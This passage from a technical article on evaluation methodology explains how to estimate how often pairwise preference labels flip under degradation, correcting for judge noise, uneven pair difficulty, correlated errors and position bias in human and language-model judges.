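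Collecting more judgements per pair also helps. Using the majority of five judgements instead of a single one raises a to 97%, b to 85% and k to 0.66. The margin with 400 pairs then falls to about 7 points, assuming all pairs are equally hard to judge.

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In their example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, largely because the study that measured false positives included only 32 uninfected people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language-model judges and adds a way to divide the calibration sample that narrows the final interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge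 Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, k here, is small.

### When the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that all the pairs in a group are equally hard to judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two language models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a pair's verdicts went against the majority for that pair. But about a third of the pairs got the same verdict every time, while for 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

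When difficulty varies, a repeat rate doesn't determine the average accuracy. By a formula that Neri uses for a related problem, a repeat rate of 74% is compatible with any average accuracy from 74% to 85%. The lower figure applies if judges are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest. If difficulty has nothing to do with which pairs flip, the true s is at least as high as the formula's estimate. However, close pairs are the most likely to flip, and they contribute least to the measured agreement, which can make the estimate far too high. In this invented example, half the pairs are lopsided and half are close:

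| | Lopsided pairs | Close pairs | All pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean and degraded pairs | 95% and 80% | 60% and 55% | – |
| Repeat agreement, clean and degraded | 91% and 68% | 52% and 51% | 71% and 59% |
| Agreement between clean and degraded judgements | 77% | 50% | 64% |
| Orders that survive | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Formula's estimate | 100% | 50% | 98% |

Analysing the groups separately removes the error, but k is only 0.02 for the close pairs. Estimating their flip rate to within 10 points from single judgements would require about 240,000 close pairs.

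Errors may also not be independent. If the same person judges both versions of a pair, memory and personal taste make the two judgements agree too often, which hides flips. If different people judge the two versions but each person repeats only their own choices, the formula counts disagreement between people as flips. The designers in *DesignPref* agreed with one another on 62.4% of choices. Suppose one designer supplied the clean label, another judged the degraded pair, and each repeated their own choices 74% of the time. The formula would then give a flip rate of 24% even if degradation had changed nothing. When the clean labels and the new judgements come from different people, the repeat judgements must also come from different people.

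*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) raises a similar problem of interpretation. Different people rated the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers as text or as speech. Speech isn't a degradation in the sense used here, because the words are the same. The average text and speech ratings favoured the same answer in only 53 pairs. These averages, each from about nine people, had a reliability of 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech. If the gaps between the paired answers' ratings were as reliable as the ratings themselves, and the true ratings were the same for text and speech, the text and speech gaps would correlate at √(0.74 × 0.81), or 0.77. By the formula used earlier for faces, noise alone would then reverse about 22% of pairs, compared with the 47% observed. The gaps are probably less reliable than the ratings, so noise may explain more of the disagreement.

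Their data also show why the test has to compare individual pairs. Speech had no significant overall effect on which answer people preferred, but it shifted preferences by different amounts on different prompts, which a comparison of averages would not have shown.

The estimate of s can come out above 1, as it would in the first example if agreement exceeded 65%. Chance could cause a small excess, but a large one would suggest that the errors weren't independent or that the repeats came from harder pairs.

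### When presentation order looks like a flip

Judges may also favour an item because it comes first, or because it comes second. Repeating the comparison in the same order doesn't reveal this, because the judge favours the same position each time.

The strongest evidence comes from language models used as judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare news summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. In seven of eight settings, the models chose the summary next to the article more often. Zarei and colleagues suggest that models rely on position when they can't distinguish the summaries by quality. If so, degradation could strengthen the effect by making items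 harder to distinguish.

With one layout, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts when shown the same summaries again in the same order, but swapping the summaries changed the winner in 46% of pairs. Suppose a researcher used this judge to test a "degradation" that left the summaries unchanged, but happened to swap the order of every pair between the clean and degraded rounds. Same-order repeats would imply that the judge was 99% accurate, so the correction would have almost no effect and the researcher would report a flip rate of 46%.

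Choosing the order at random every time, including for the repeats, fixes this. A preference for one position then lowers a and b, and the formula still holds. In the same example, half the repeats would use the same order and half the opposite one, so about 76% would agree. The clean and "degraded" judgements would agree at the same rate, so the formula would correctly give a flip rate of zero.

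Judging every pair in both orders separates preference for an item from preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 (the item shown first is much better) to −2 (the item shown second is much better). Half the difference between the two verdicts measures the preference for an item, and half their sum measures the preference for a position. If a judge gives +2 and then +1 after the swap, the judge prefers the item originally shown first by 0.5 and the first position by 1.5.

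When the order of two answers is swapped, judge noise alone can't change the winner more than half the time. If a judge picks the better item with probability p each time, independently, two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that swaps changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons by four older open-weight models. For Gemma 2 the figure was 78.8%, the rate expected from a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time. Agreement below 50% in a flip test likewise can't come from judge noise alone.

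Newer models differ widely in position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When each pair was shown in both orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times for one pair.

Allowing ties didn't reliably help by itself. Zarei and colleagues got better results when they also asked the judge to assess each summary in writing before comparing the two on separate criteria, such as fluency. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. But the judge then picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, which would leave few usable pairs for a flip test.

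People show order effects too. Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study rated the second answer slightly higher in both text and speech. *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* estimates noise and order bias together from how often people repeat a choice and how often they pick the first recording.

A model judge can still disagree with people after the order effect is removed. In *MEDit-Bench*, Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026) had a model compare professional video edits with AI edits. Its verdicts agreed across identical runs 83% to 87% of the time, but it preferred the professional edit in 55.6% of comparisons when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second. Averaged over both orders, it preferred the AI edits 62% of the time, while people preferred the professional edits about 57% of the time.

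### Responding to the result

The flip rate measures how many labels are wrong, but a developer's remedy depends on which pairs flip and why. Length is one of the easier causes to test. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a winner. After the models rewrote the summaries to a fixed share of the article's length, the longer one won only 57%, although the rewriting may also have changed the content.

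| Finding | How it appears in the test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Only confidence falls | Judges repeat themselves less often, but s stays near 1 | Keep the label and reduce its weight, for example with a spread that grows with the noise |
| Attributes conflict | Flips are concentrated in pairs whose winner was behind on an attribute that survives degradation | Filter out those pairs, as LPO's developers did, or have people label the degraded versions |
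| Outcomes are spread out | New completions of the same two items often have different winners | Sample several continuations of each item, or compare candidates that start from the same noisy image |
| Lengths differ | The clean winner was usually longer, and its lead shrinks at equal length | Cut both items to the same length before comparing or training |
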